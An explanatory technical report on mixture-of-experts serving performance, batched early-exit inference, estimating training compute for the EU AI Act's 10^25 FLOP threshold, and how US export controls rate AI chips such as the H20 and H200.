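
They then changed the routing so that each token kept only its three highest-scoring experts and filled its other five places with experts that the batch was already using. The average number of experts in use fell to 25.1, and the time per layer fell from 176 to 107 microseconds, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Each token still used eight experts, except in the smallest batches, so the operation count hardly changed. The change saved 2.9 microseconds for each expert no longer in use. Reading one expert's 9.4 MB of weights at the H100's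 full bandwidth takes 2.8 microseconds, so memory traffic explains nearly all of the saving.

The same paper describes a side effect of recorded graphs. The serving software padded batches of seven tokens to eight, and the padded batches ran more slowly than batches of eight real tokens because the padding token tended to be routed to experts that none of the real tokens used.

When a model is spread over more chips, each chip has less data to read. When Li and colleagues spread DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 64 GPUs instead of 8, with 128 tokens on each, the time per layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 320-GPU unit for decoding DeepSeek-V3, in which each GPU holds a single expert per layer.

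### Waiting for the busiest chip

A layer isn't finished until the slowest chip has returned its results. *PROBE* (2026) measured the imbalance ratio, the load of the busiest chip divided by the average load, with the experts spread over eight chips. During decode, the ratio varied between 1.43 and 2.28 as requests came and went and the subject of the text changed. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that uneven load across experts slowed all 288 processors in Huawei's system.

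With 8,192 tokens per GPU, *ISER-MoE* (2026) fitted the time of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro layer on NVIDIA's GB200 as

time = 513 + 1,051 × R microseconds,

where R is the imbalance between the chips. Perfect balance (R = 1) gives 1,564 microseconds. If the busiest chip has twice the average load, the layer takes 2,615, or 67% longer, for the same total number of operations.

Imbalance can speed up a layer when there are few tokens. Li and colleagues artificially routed more tokens to some experts than to others. With 1,024 tokens per GPU, this slowed the layers they tested by 50–70%. With one token per GPU, it cut the time for a layer of Kimi-K3, another large MoE model, from 85 to 66 microseconds, because the tokens shared more experts and the GPUs had fewer experts to read.

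Developers try to even out the load across experts during training. For DeepSeek-V3, they added an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowered that number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. According to *GEM* (2026), models trained this way still show significant imbalance in use, because users' texts differ from the training data. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experts don't need equal loads as long as the total load on each chip is similar.

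Operators can also copy popular experts onto other chips. In DeepSeek's prefill system, each of 32 GPUs holds eight experts plus a copy of one popular expert, and the software updates which experts are copied about every ten minutes. Newer systems react faster. *FreeBalance* (2026) predicts the load before tokens reach a layer, and it reduced the ratio of the busiest chip's load to the average by up to 32.8%. Prefill latency fell by only 13.1%, because much of the model's work doesn't involve experts. *vExpert* (2026) reports a 30% reduction in latency, but only for a single badly balanced layer of DeepSeek-V3.1.

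Balancing tokens across chips can make decode slower. Suppose four tokens need an expert that has copies on two chips. Sending two tokens to each copy balances the tokens, but both chips then have to read the expert's weights instead of one. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this with Qwen3-30B in *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime*. Adding 50% more expert copies cut prefill latency by 17%, but raised the number of experts in use during decode by nearly 30% and decode latency by 14%. When they instead balanced the number of experts in use on each chip, decode latency fell by 11–22% across several models.

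### Exchanging tokens between chips

With one token per GPU, the exchange of data between Li and colleagues' GPUs took 49 microseconds, although the links could carry the data in less than one. Most of this time was a fixed delay while GPUs signalled to one another that the data was ready and copied it into the order the next kernel required. Li and colleagues wrote a version in which each GPU places tokens directly in the receiving GPU's memory, where the expert kernel can read them without another copy. This cut the exchange to 18 microseconds and halved the time for the whole layer to 37 microseconds, with the same expert operations.

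For larger amounts of data, the bandwidth of the links matters more. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates the time for a system where each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

The system alternates between two batches, so that one can compute while the other communicates. Each layer therefore takes at least as long as two such exchanges. Over 61 layers, that comes to at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. Links of 900 GB/s would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical limits for the same model, with the same operation count.

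If arithmetic takes longer than communication, overlapping the two can hide the exchange completely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) derives the condition. Let h be the number of values in a token and d the width of an expert. Processing one token in one expert takes 6hd FLOP and moves 3h bytes, a ratio of 2d FLOP per byte, which is 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A chip can hide the exchange if its FLOP/s divided by its link bandwidth is at most this ratio. At 989 TFLOP/s, an H200 would need a link of at least 161 GB/s, so a 50 GB/s network would be too slow.

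Communication is harder to overlap with computation when experts are narrower and chips are faster, which may explain why published findings differ. DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation in its V4 models, while *LatentMoE* (2026) calculates that communication dominates large-batch serving in its example.

DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel overlaps communication with computation by dividing the experts into waves. While the chip computes one wave, the tokens for the next arrive and the results of the previous one leave. DeepSeek reports that this is 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast where latency matters most. In Li and colleagues' test with 4,096 tokens per GPU, MegaMoE cut the time per layer from 1,290 to 766 microseconds. With one token per GPU, it took 50 microseconds and was slower than their own version with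 separate kernels, which avoids exchanging information about the tokens in advance.

Training faces the same problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so without overlap the chips would spend roughly half their time on communication. DeepSeek's schedule pairs the forward pass of one group of data with the backward pass of another, so that almost all communication happens during computation. The router also reduces communication by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. But DeepSeek still assigned 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to communication, and the tensor cores in those units did no arithmetic while the units handled it.

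### Early exit in a batch

A small classifier or the model's own output layer, applied at an intermediate layer, makes the prediction that determines whether a token exits early. Later tokens may still need the keys and values that the skipped layers would have computed for that token, so the software has to do some extra work to fill them in.

Suppose the dense 30-billion-parameter model generates text for 32 users, and half of the tokens could stop after layer 30 of 60. The operation count falls by a quarter, from 1,920 to 1,440 GFLOP per step. But the other 16 tokens still need the remaining layers, and an H200 takes as long to read those layers for 16 tokens as for 32, so the minimum time stays at 12.5 milliseconds. The model could skip the later layers only if all 32 tokens stopped early, which would happen about once in four billion steps if each had an independent 50% chance.

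Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, tested early exit with Llama-2-70B on a GB200. They made tokens skip the later layers at random so that they could control how often this happened. If 90% of tokens stop after a quarter of the layers, a single request should run 3.1 times as fast. In a batch, letting each token exit individually sped up inference by at most 7%.

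Forcing the whole batch to follow the majority saves more time but damages the output. On a 13-billion-parameter model trained for early exit, majority voting reduced accuracy on the reasoning test BBH from 43% to 13%.

Liu and colleagues' system re-forms the batch instead. It holds tokens that need the later layers until more have accumulated, so the GPU reads those layers once for all of them. In the 32-user example, 16 tokens finish after the first half of the model and 16 wait. The system then runs the first half again on the next tokens for the 16 users whose tokens finished. Eight of these finish and eight join the queue. The second half then processes the 24 waiting tokens. This produces 48 tokens in 18.75 milliseconds, the same rate as 32 tokens in 12.5 milliseconds without early exit.

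Waiting increases speed only if the share of tokens that exit is larger than the share of layers they pass through first. Here both are half, so it gives no gain. With 90% of tokens exiting after a quarter of the layers, waiting made Llama-2-70B up to 2.05 times as fast. Letting the waiting requests continue from a provisional guess, which the later layers then checked, raised the speedup to more than 2.2 times when 40% of the guesses were right. However, output became less even, with the longest pauses between tokens growing to 2.64 times their usual length.

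Operation counts predict speed better when arithmetic is the limit. With 527 requests in a batch on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, letting each token skip layers individually worked about as well as Liu and colleagues' system, which was 1.97 times as fast as the full model.

These tests used artificial exits, and real models seldom exit that often without a large loss of quality. On a summarisation task with models trained for early exit, exiting early made the system 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, with little or no loss of quality. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) finds that the potential for early exit has declined in recent generations of models. It remains highest in dense models with more than about 20 billion parameters.

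## Estimating training compute from chip-hours

The European Union's AI Act sets its training threshold in operations, so the length of a training run doesn't directly determine whether a model exceeds it. But developers usually estimate the number of operations rather than count them during training, and one common method starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. To convert these chip-hours into operations, a developer needs to know what fraction of the chips' rated speed the training achieved. An error in that fraction can put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

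### Two methods and a margin of error

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

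In an annex, the European Commission allows providers (the companies that place models on the market) to use any method of estimation. In their best judgement, the result must be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they have to document their assumptions. The annex describes two methods. The first is based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

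The second method is based on the model's architecture. It multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, this comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is the 6ND rule with different letters. It contains neither time nor chip speed, so a provider that knows P and D can ignore the gap between count and time.

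Two of the Commission's counting rules remove differences in reported compute that come only from how a developer ran the training. The first counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations, which offers some support for this rule. The second lets providers exclude operations used to recompute activations (intermediate results) to save memory. Without this exclusion, two developers who trained the same model on the same data could report 6PD and 8PD because one had less memory.

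The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the guidelines. At the start of May 2026, its download page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so the dates are probably mistakes. The EU amended the Act itself in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, despite calls to do so.

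### Where the factor of six comes from

Training requires three matrix products of the same size for each parameter matrix: one for the forward pass, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to calculate how to change the parameters. Each takes two FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of six.

The factor changes if a developer freezes part of the model, for instance when adding image understanding to a finished language model. The software doesn't have to calculate changes to a frozen parameter, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP for it instead of six. If the developer isn't training anything before the frozen layers, the software doesn't have to pass the error back through them either, so the count falls to two.

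For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, while the Commission offers its short formula only for dense models.

The formula also leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues tested how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000.

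A simple calculation shows why the difference was so small. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the 2N rule gives 24 × layers × width² FLOP per token. Attention adds 2 × layers × context length × width. As a share of the first figure, that is

context length ÷ (12 × width).

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the operation count for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,000. These percentages are the same in training, which takes about three times as many operations for both attention and the rest of the model. If 5% of the training used the longer texts, the average is about 7%, close to the result of the detailed calculation.

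Attention can add much more compute in a narrower model. If a developer trained the 30-billion-parameter model entirely on texts of 32,000 tokens, attention would add about 40%, and the short formula's error would exceed the Commission's 30% margin.

A footnote in the annex probably contains a mistake on this point. The European Commission considers a dense model large enough for the short formula if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Every current language model easily meets that condition, and the 30-billion-parameter model would meet it even with a context of a billion tokens. The calculation above uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters, and by that standard the same model fails well before its context reaches 100,000 tokens.

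### What utilisation measures

Utilisation is the rate at which the chips perform the operations that the model requires, divided by their combined peak rate:

U = (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H).

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak throughput that goes to the operations the model requires. If a 30-billion-parameter model trains at 2,000 tokens per second per H100, each chip does 360 TFLOP/s of required work, which is 36% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak.

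According to Erben and colleagues, language model training usually reaches between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak operations per second. They attribute the shortfall to the time it takes to move data and to calculations that have to wait for others. Even within that range, the same number of chip-hours can represent three times as many operations in one run as in another.

Monitoring tools show a different figure under almost the same name. In NVIDIA's standard tool, nvidia-smi, "GPU utilisation" is the share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running, whether it was multiplying matrices at full speed, waiting for memory or exchanging data with other chips. A chip that generates text for a single user can therefore show close to 100% while it performs arithmetic at 0.5% of its peak. The Commission's annex defines U only as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", so a provider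 could easily use the figure from a monitoring tool by mistake. The formula gives the number of operations the model requires only if U is MFU.

A third figure, which engineers often call hardware FLOP utilisation, includes recomputation. If the chips recompute every activation, it is one-third higher than MFU. A provider that uses this figure has to subtract the recomputed operations to follow the Commission's rule.

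The utilisation figure must also cover the same period as the chip-hours. Suppose a cluster trains at 40% utilisation for 54 days and spends another 6 restarting after failures. Its average over the 60 days is 36%, so multiplying 40% by the full 60 days would overstate the total compute by 11%. Well-run projects probably lose less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% in the training of Llama 3.

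### 6,000 chips for 60 days

A cluster of 6,000 H100s that trains one dense model for 60 days at 16 bits uses 8.64 million chip-hours, or 31.1 billion chip-seconds. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip, it could perform at most 3.08 × 10^25 FLOP. If its model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was 25%, the training compute was 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If its MFU was 50%, the training compute was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The total crosses the threshold at an MFU of 32.5%, which is an ordinary value.

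Now suppose that the true MFU was 25% and the developer recomputed all the activations. Each of the following figures might be on hand when someone fills in the formula:

| Figure used for U | Value | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | 25% | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation including recomputation | 33% | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The 50% in the Commission's worked examples | 50% | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
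| Share of time the chips were busy | 95% | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the first figure leads to the right side of the threshold.

With the 30% margin, any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range that includes the threshold, so we can't tell whether the true total is above it. For this cluster, this interval corresponds to an estimated utilisation between 25% and 46%, which covers much of the normal range.

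A provider also cannot meet the margin by assuming a typical value. If it assumes 40%, the middle of Erben and colleagues' range, its estimate meets the margin only if the true figure is between 28% and 52%, which excludes runs at 20% or 60%. The provider therefore needs either a measurement from its own training run or the number of tokens.

Providers sometimes have to estimate training compute before they can measure anything. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. A developer that has booked 6,000 chips for 60 days but hasn't fixed the amount of data has to forecast utilisation. If training then runs slower than expected, stopping after 60 days lowers the operation count because the model processes fewer tokens, while continuing until it has processed all the planned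 data uses more chip-hours but leaves the count unchanged.

### Choosing the peak rate

A chip has several peak rates, and the right one depends on the number format and on whether the training skips zeros. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit arithmetic typically runs twice as fast as 16-bit on the same chip. NVIDIA's sparse ratings double the figure again. If the 6,000 H100s trained a dense model at 16 bits and reached 25% of the correct peak, the four ratings give these totals:

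| Rating used for H | TFLOP/s | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The estimate can also be too low. If the developer trained at 8 bits and reached 25% of the 8-bit peak, the true total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but an estimate based on the 16-bit rating would be half that.

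An error in the chip's peak rate cancels out if the utilisation figure was calculated from the same rate. The estimate can be wrong if the peak rate comes from a data sheet and the utilisation from another document, because the utilisation may be based on a different peak rate.

Many developers now mix formats within one training run. Suppose half the operations in the matrix products run at 8 bits and half at 16. An H100 working at full speed would then average 1,319 TFLOP/s, less than the midpoint of the two ratings because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half. When several models with different formats run on one chip at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format and accepting that the total may be too high. Applying that rule to this example would overstate the total by 50%. The Commission explains how to average the peak rates of different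 chips, but not of different formats on one chip.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can halve the chip-hours, but it doesn't change the operation count, 6PD, because all operations count equally. An estimate based on chip-hours that assumes 16-bit training will therefore be too low for developers who have switched.

### Chip time spent generating data

The chips in a training cluster don't spend all their time on training passes. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count.

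Generating text uses far less of a chip's peak rate than training does. When an H200 runs the 30-billion-parameter model with eight sequences of 32,000 tokens, its utilisation is at most about 3%.

Suppose the 6,000 H100s spend 20 of their 60 days generating data at 3% utilisation and the other 40 days training at 40%. The training takes 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the generation 0.3 × 10^24, for a total of 8.5 × 10^24. If the developer measures utilisation only during training and applies 40% to all 60 days, it gets 1.23 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission's formula gives the right answer if U is an average over all the work, but estimating the two activities separately is safer in practice. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from them.

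Chip-hour records may also include work that providers can leave out of their compute totals. The Commission's list of such work includes evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models (which score another model's answers), and training a larger model from which the new one learns. Erben and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation figures can't separate processes that run on it at the same time. Developers would have to run the excluded work on separate hardware, which could slow communication. They therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques. The architecture method doesn't have this problem, because it calculates the compute for each part from that part's own parameters and tokens.

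### One-bit models and the 0.16ND figure

In a one-bit model such as BitNet, each parameter is either +1 or −1. Multiplying by one only keeps or reverses the other number's sign, so a suitable chip could replace the multiplications with additions and subtractions. Erben and colleagues suggest this could reduce the training formula from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND.

They derive the figure from energy use. For a 30-billion-parameter model on chips made with a 7-nanometre process, they put the energy of a 16-bit multiplication and addition at 7.66 picojoules, and that of the one-bit equivalents at 0.20. The ratio is 38.3, and dividing 6 by it gives about 0.16.

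But an addition that uses less energy is still one operation. If energy determined the count, a model's training compute would depend on the manufacturing process of the chip. The same reasoning would give 8-bit operations less weight than 16-bit ones, whereas the Commission counts all precisions equally. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed, but their formula doesn't do this. Their footnote also describes 0.16ND as a formula for inference, although the 6 in the calculation is the factor for training.

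Counting the operations in the three matrix products gives a total of 4ND, 25 times the proposed figure. In the forward product, sign changes replace the multiplications, which leaves about one addition per parameter per token, or ND in total. The product that passes the error back also uses the one-bit parameters, so it takes another ND. The third product multiplies the inputs by the errors and doesn't involve the parameters, so it still takes 2ND. If the developer trains on ordinary GPUs with software that performs the multiplications anyway, the total is still 6ND.

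The choice of formula greatly changes how much training a model can do before it reaches the threshold. A one-bit model with 30 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 56 trillion tokens at 6ND, 83 trillion at 4ND, and 2,100 trillion at 0.16ND. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times, so their method could also give any coefficient from about 0.15 to 0.68. The Commission's annex doesn't say whether integer additions count as floating-point operations, and a regulator would have to decide this before applying any of these formulas to one-bit training.

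### Checking one method against the other

A regulator or researcher who knows the number of parameters, tokens and chip-hours can calculate the utilisation that they imply:

U = 6PD ÷ (N × L × H).

If the implied utilisation is far outside the usual 20–60%, at least one of the numbers is probably wrong or refers to something else. Suppose a developer reports training a 30-billion-parameter dense model on 45 trillion tokens with the 6,000 H100s. The architecture method gives 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a plausible utilisation of 26%. If the model were a mixture of experts with 300 billion total parameters and 30 billion active, using the total by mistake would imply 263%, which is impossible. A utilisation of 5% might mean that the developer left some of the training data out of its report, or that the chips spent much of their time on other work.

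One of the European Commission's examples shows how useful this check can be. To support the 10^23 criterion, the annex estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models, six from their architecture and two from chip-hours. One of the latter two, Model H, is a language model with one billion parameters that used 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that its training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. 6PD gives the same total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list.

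The utilisation was probably much lower than 50%, or some of the chip-hours were used for work other than training passes through Model H, such as running a larger model to teach it. If the developer used 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the other examples, 6PD gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the implied utilisation is 16%. With fewer than about 17 trillion tokens, the model would be below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that it helps to justify.

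The check is much less likely to catch errors of a factor of two, because normal utilisation varies threefold. If someone uses a chip's sparse rating for a dense run at 50% utilisation, the implied utilisation is 25%, which also looks normal. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. That agreement is close enough for comparing models across several orders of magnitude, but not for classifying a model near the threshold.

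The two methods may also agree only because they use the same data. Developers usually calculate MFU from the number of tokens they process per second. Substituting that calculation into the hardware formula gives

N × L × H × (6 × P × D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H) = 6PD.

The number of chips, the training time and the peak rate all cancel out, so the hardware method repeats any errors the developer made in P or D. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips or similar training runs.

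Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation. It works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture or the size of their dataset. Cloud companies could also confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long. For a developer's own estimate, the architecture method seems better because it avoids the least certain number in the hardware formula. Chip-hours are more useful to outsiders who want to check what a developer has declared.

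Demand for such checks is growing. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups argue that the EU AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Chip-hours alone are sometimes enough to tell whether a training run reached 10^25 FLOP. At 16 bits, an H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a dense run of less than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have reached the threshold, however efficient it was. A run of more than 14 million hours very probably did, since even 20% utilisation would be enough. For a run between these limits, such as the example's 8.64 million hours, an inspector would also need the developer's utilisation logs or the number of parameters and tokens. Both limits are half as high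 for 8-bit training.

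## Rated chip speed in export controls and cluster limits

A threshold on training compute applies to the total number of operations, and a chip's rated speed matters only as one way to estimate that total. Export controls restrict chips based on the rated speed itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US controls aim to limit China's ability to develop weapons with large-scale AI by restricting the chips needed to train the most advanced models. Whether the controls succeed depends on what the chips can do in practice, so the gap between rated and real speed could matter much more for them than for the EU's threshold.

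### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, rates chips by their total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of MACs per second. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies, or of the longer one if they differ. The factor of 2 counts each MAC as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TFLOP/s figure on the data sheet.

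CSET explains two further conventions. The rating uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, so a maker leaves out any gain from skipping zeros. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the maker works out the value for each and takes the highest. For the H200, this gives:

| Bit length | Dense rating | Rating × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 TFLOP/s | 4,288 |
| 16 | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 15,832 |
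| 8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 15,832 |

The H200's TPP is therefore 15,832. NVIDIA's sparse rating would have doubled it to 31,664.

The 8-bit and 16-bit TPP values are equal because halving the bit length doubles the chip's speed. The European Commission's guidelines count all operations alike, so under them an H200 performs twice as many operations in an hour at 8 bits as at 16, and converting a TPP figure into the EU's FLOP requires knowing the precision.

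Weighting by bit length works less well when a chip has a format that few developers use. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, puts the 4-bit speed of NVIDIA's newer B300 at three times its 8-bit speed. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the B300's TPP is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8 bits, and the export rules use the higher value. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that trained large models at 4 bits in a way that used this extra speed. For anyone training at 8 bits, the B300's TPP overstates its advantage over the H200 by half.

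The controls also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. CSET notes that the area includes caches but excludes separate memory stacks, and covers only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H200's logic die measures about 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4.

Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence for export to China if it has

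- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could use a faster procedure for these chips.

CSET suggests that officials worried about buyers using larger numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips, so officials added density as a sign of how advanced a chip is. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need a logic area of about 811 mm² to avoid the regular licence, nearly as large as the H200's. Makers also can't avoid the thresholds by splitting a processor into several small ones, because the thresholds apply to everything on one circuit board.

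### Earlier ratings

The United States rated computers for export by their theoretical speed long before AI was a concern. Until 2006 it used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of operations per second. This measure multiplied each processor's speed by 1/3 + (word length in bits ÷ 96), then combined the processors using further factors. A 64-bit operation counted twice as much as a 16-bit one, compared with four times as much under TPP. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that limits on individual machines couldn't stop buyers from linking many smaller ones.

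Adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced it, is a simpler sum. It adds up the processors' peak speeds in 64-bit operations, after multiplying each by 0.9 for a vector processor (one that applies an instruction to many numbers at once) or 0.3 for any other processor. The unit is the weighted trillion operations per second, or WT.

Export controls still use adjusted peak performance (APP) alongside total processing performance (TPP). In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that APP describes the combined performance of several chips, while TPP describes one. The rule controls computers with an APP above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). But APP covers only 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks hardly use, so a maker can greatly improve a chip for AI without raising its APP. The H200's 64-bit rating, for example, is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rating.

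TPP replaced an October 2022 figure that multiplied bit length by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. A company complained that the rule didn't define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition. The same ambiguity makes published counts for one network differ by a factor of two. At 16 bits, the limit of 4,800 meant 300 TFLOP/s if a MAC counted as two operations, or 600 TFLOP/s if it counted as one. The bureau agreed that the figure was ambiguous and gave TPP a fixed formula.

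A second weakness of the 2022 rule was that it controlled a chip only if both the chip and its links to other chips were fast. NVIDIA designed versions for China with slower links, and CSET reports that the bureau thought such chips could be nearly as good for training. In 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the test.

### The H20 and the H200

NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 thresholds. Its 16-bit rating of 148 TFLOP/s gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one part of the lower tier begins. A density of 3.2 would have put it in the other part, but its density is about 2.9 if its logic die is the same size as the H200's. NVIDIA still gave it about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has.

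The roofline bound gives these minimum times for the dense 30-billion-parameter model, with one user:

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth | Reading a 1,000-token prompt | Generating one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 405 ms | 15.0 ms |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 61 ms | 17.9 ms |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 61 ms | 12.5 ms |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. It also processes the prompt 6.7 times as fast, but it generates text only 1.2 times as fast. The H20 even generates text faster than the H100, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Processing the 1,000-token prompt and generating a 500-token answer takes at least 7.9 seconds on the H20 and 6.3 seconds on the H200.

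These limits are calculated rather than measured, and real chips fall short of them by different amounts. For a small model, launch overhead would probably narrow the difference between the chips further, because that overhead depends mainly on the CPU.

The H20 does worse when it serves many users with short texts. Its balance point is 37 FLOP per byte, compared with 206 for the H200, so at 16-bit precision arithmetic starts to limit its speed at about 37 sequences. With 206 short sequences, the H200 is again 6.7 times as fast. Beyond about 6,000 tokens of context, reading a sequence's stored context takes longer than its arithmetic even on the H20, so the H200 stays only about 1.2 times as fast for batches of equal size.

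Memory size also affects speed. The original H20 has 96 GB, which leaves room beside the model for three sequences of 32,000 tokens, while the H200 has room for eight. At those batch sizes, the H20 can generate at most about 134 tokens per second and the H200 about 280. The H200 is then roughly twice as fast, a ratio that neither TPP nor bandwidth predicts.

TPP is a better guide to training speed, because training is usually limited by arithmetic. It may still overstate the difference somewhat, because the H20's memory is fast relative to its arithmetic units, so those units are easier to keep supplied with data.

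IFP's report describes the H200 as "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20, which roughly matches the difference in their arithmetic speed. But the same report explains that memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck for inference, and the H200 has 20% more bandwidth than the H20. The sixfold figure is therefore quite misleading as a guide to how many Chinese users a shipment of H20s could serve.

### Limits on memory bandwidth

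US officials have since begun to control bandwidth as well. In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed.

The controls list high-bandwidth memory separately, with a threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre of memory chip. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports the Bureau of Industry and Security's view that every stack then in production exceeded this threshold. Without such memory, a Chinese company can build a processor that does arithmetic quickly but still generates text slowly.

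Bandwidth became part of the published test for whole chips in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case if it has

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall within its limits. Previously, regulators presumed that they would refuse export licenses for such chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, slightly below both limits. If the rule had used sparse ratings, the H200 would have exceeded the TPP limit.

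The two limits correspond to the two terms of the roofline bound. A chip just under both could read the 1,000-token prompt in about 46 milliseconds and generate a token in 9.2 milliseconds. An exporter has to meet both limits to get the more lenient review, so a chipmaker can't qualify by lowering one figure and raising the other, as NVIDIA could under the 2022 rule.

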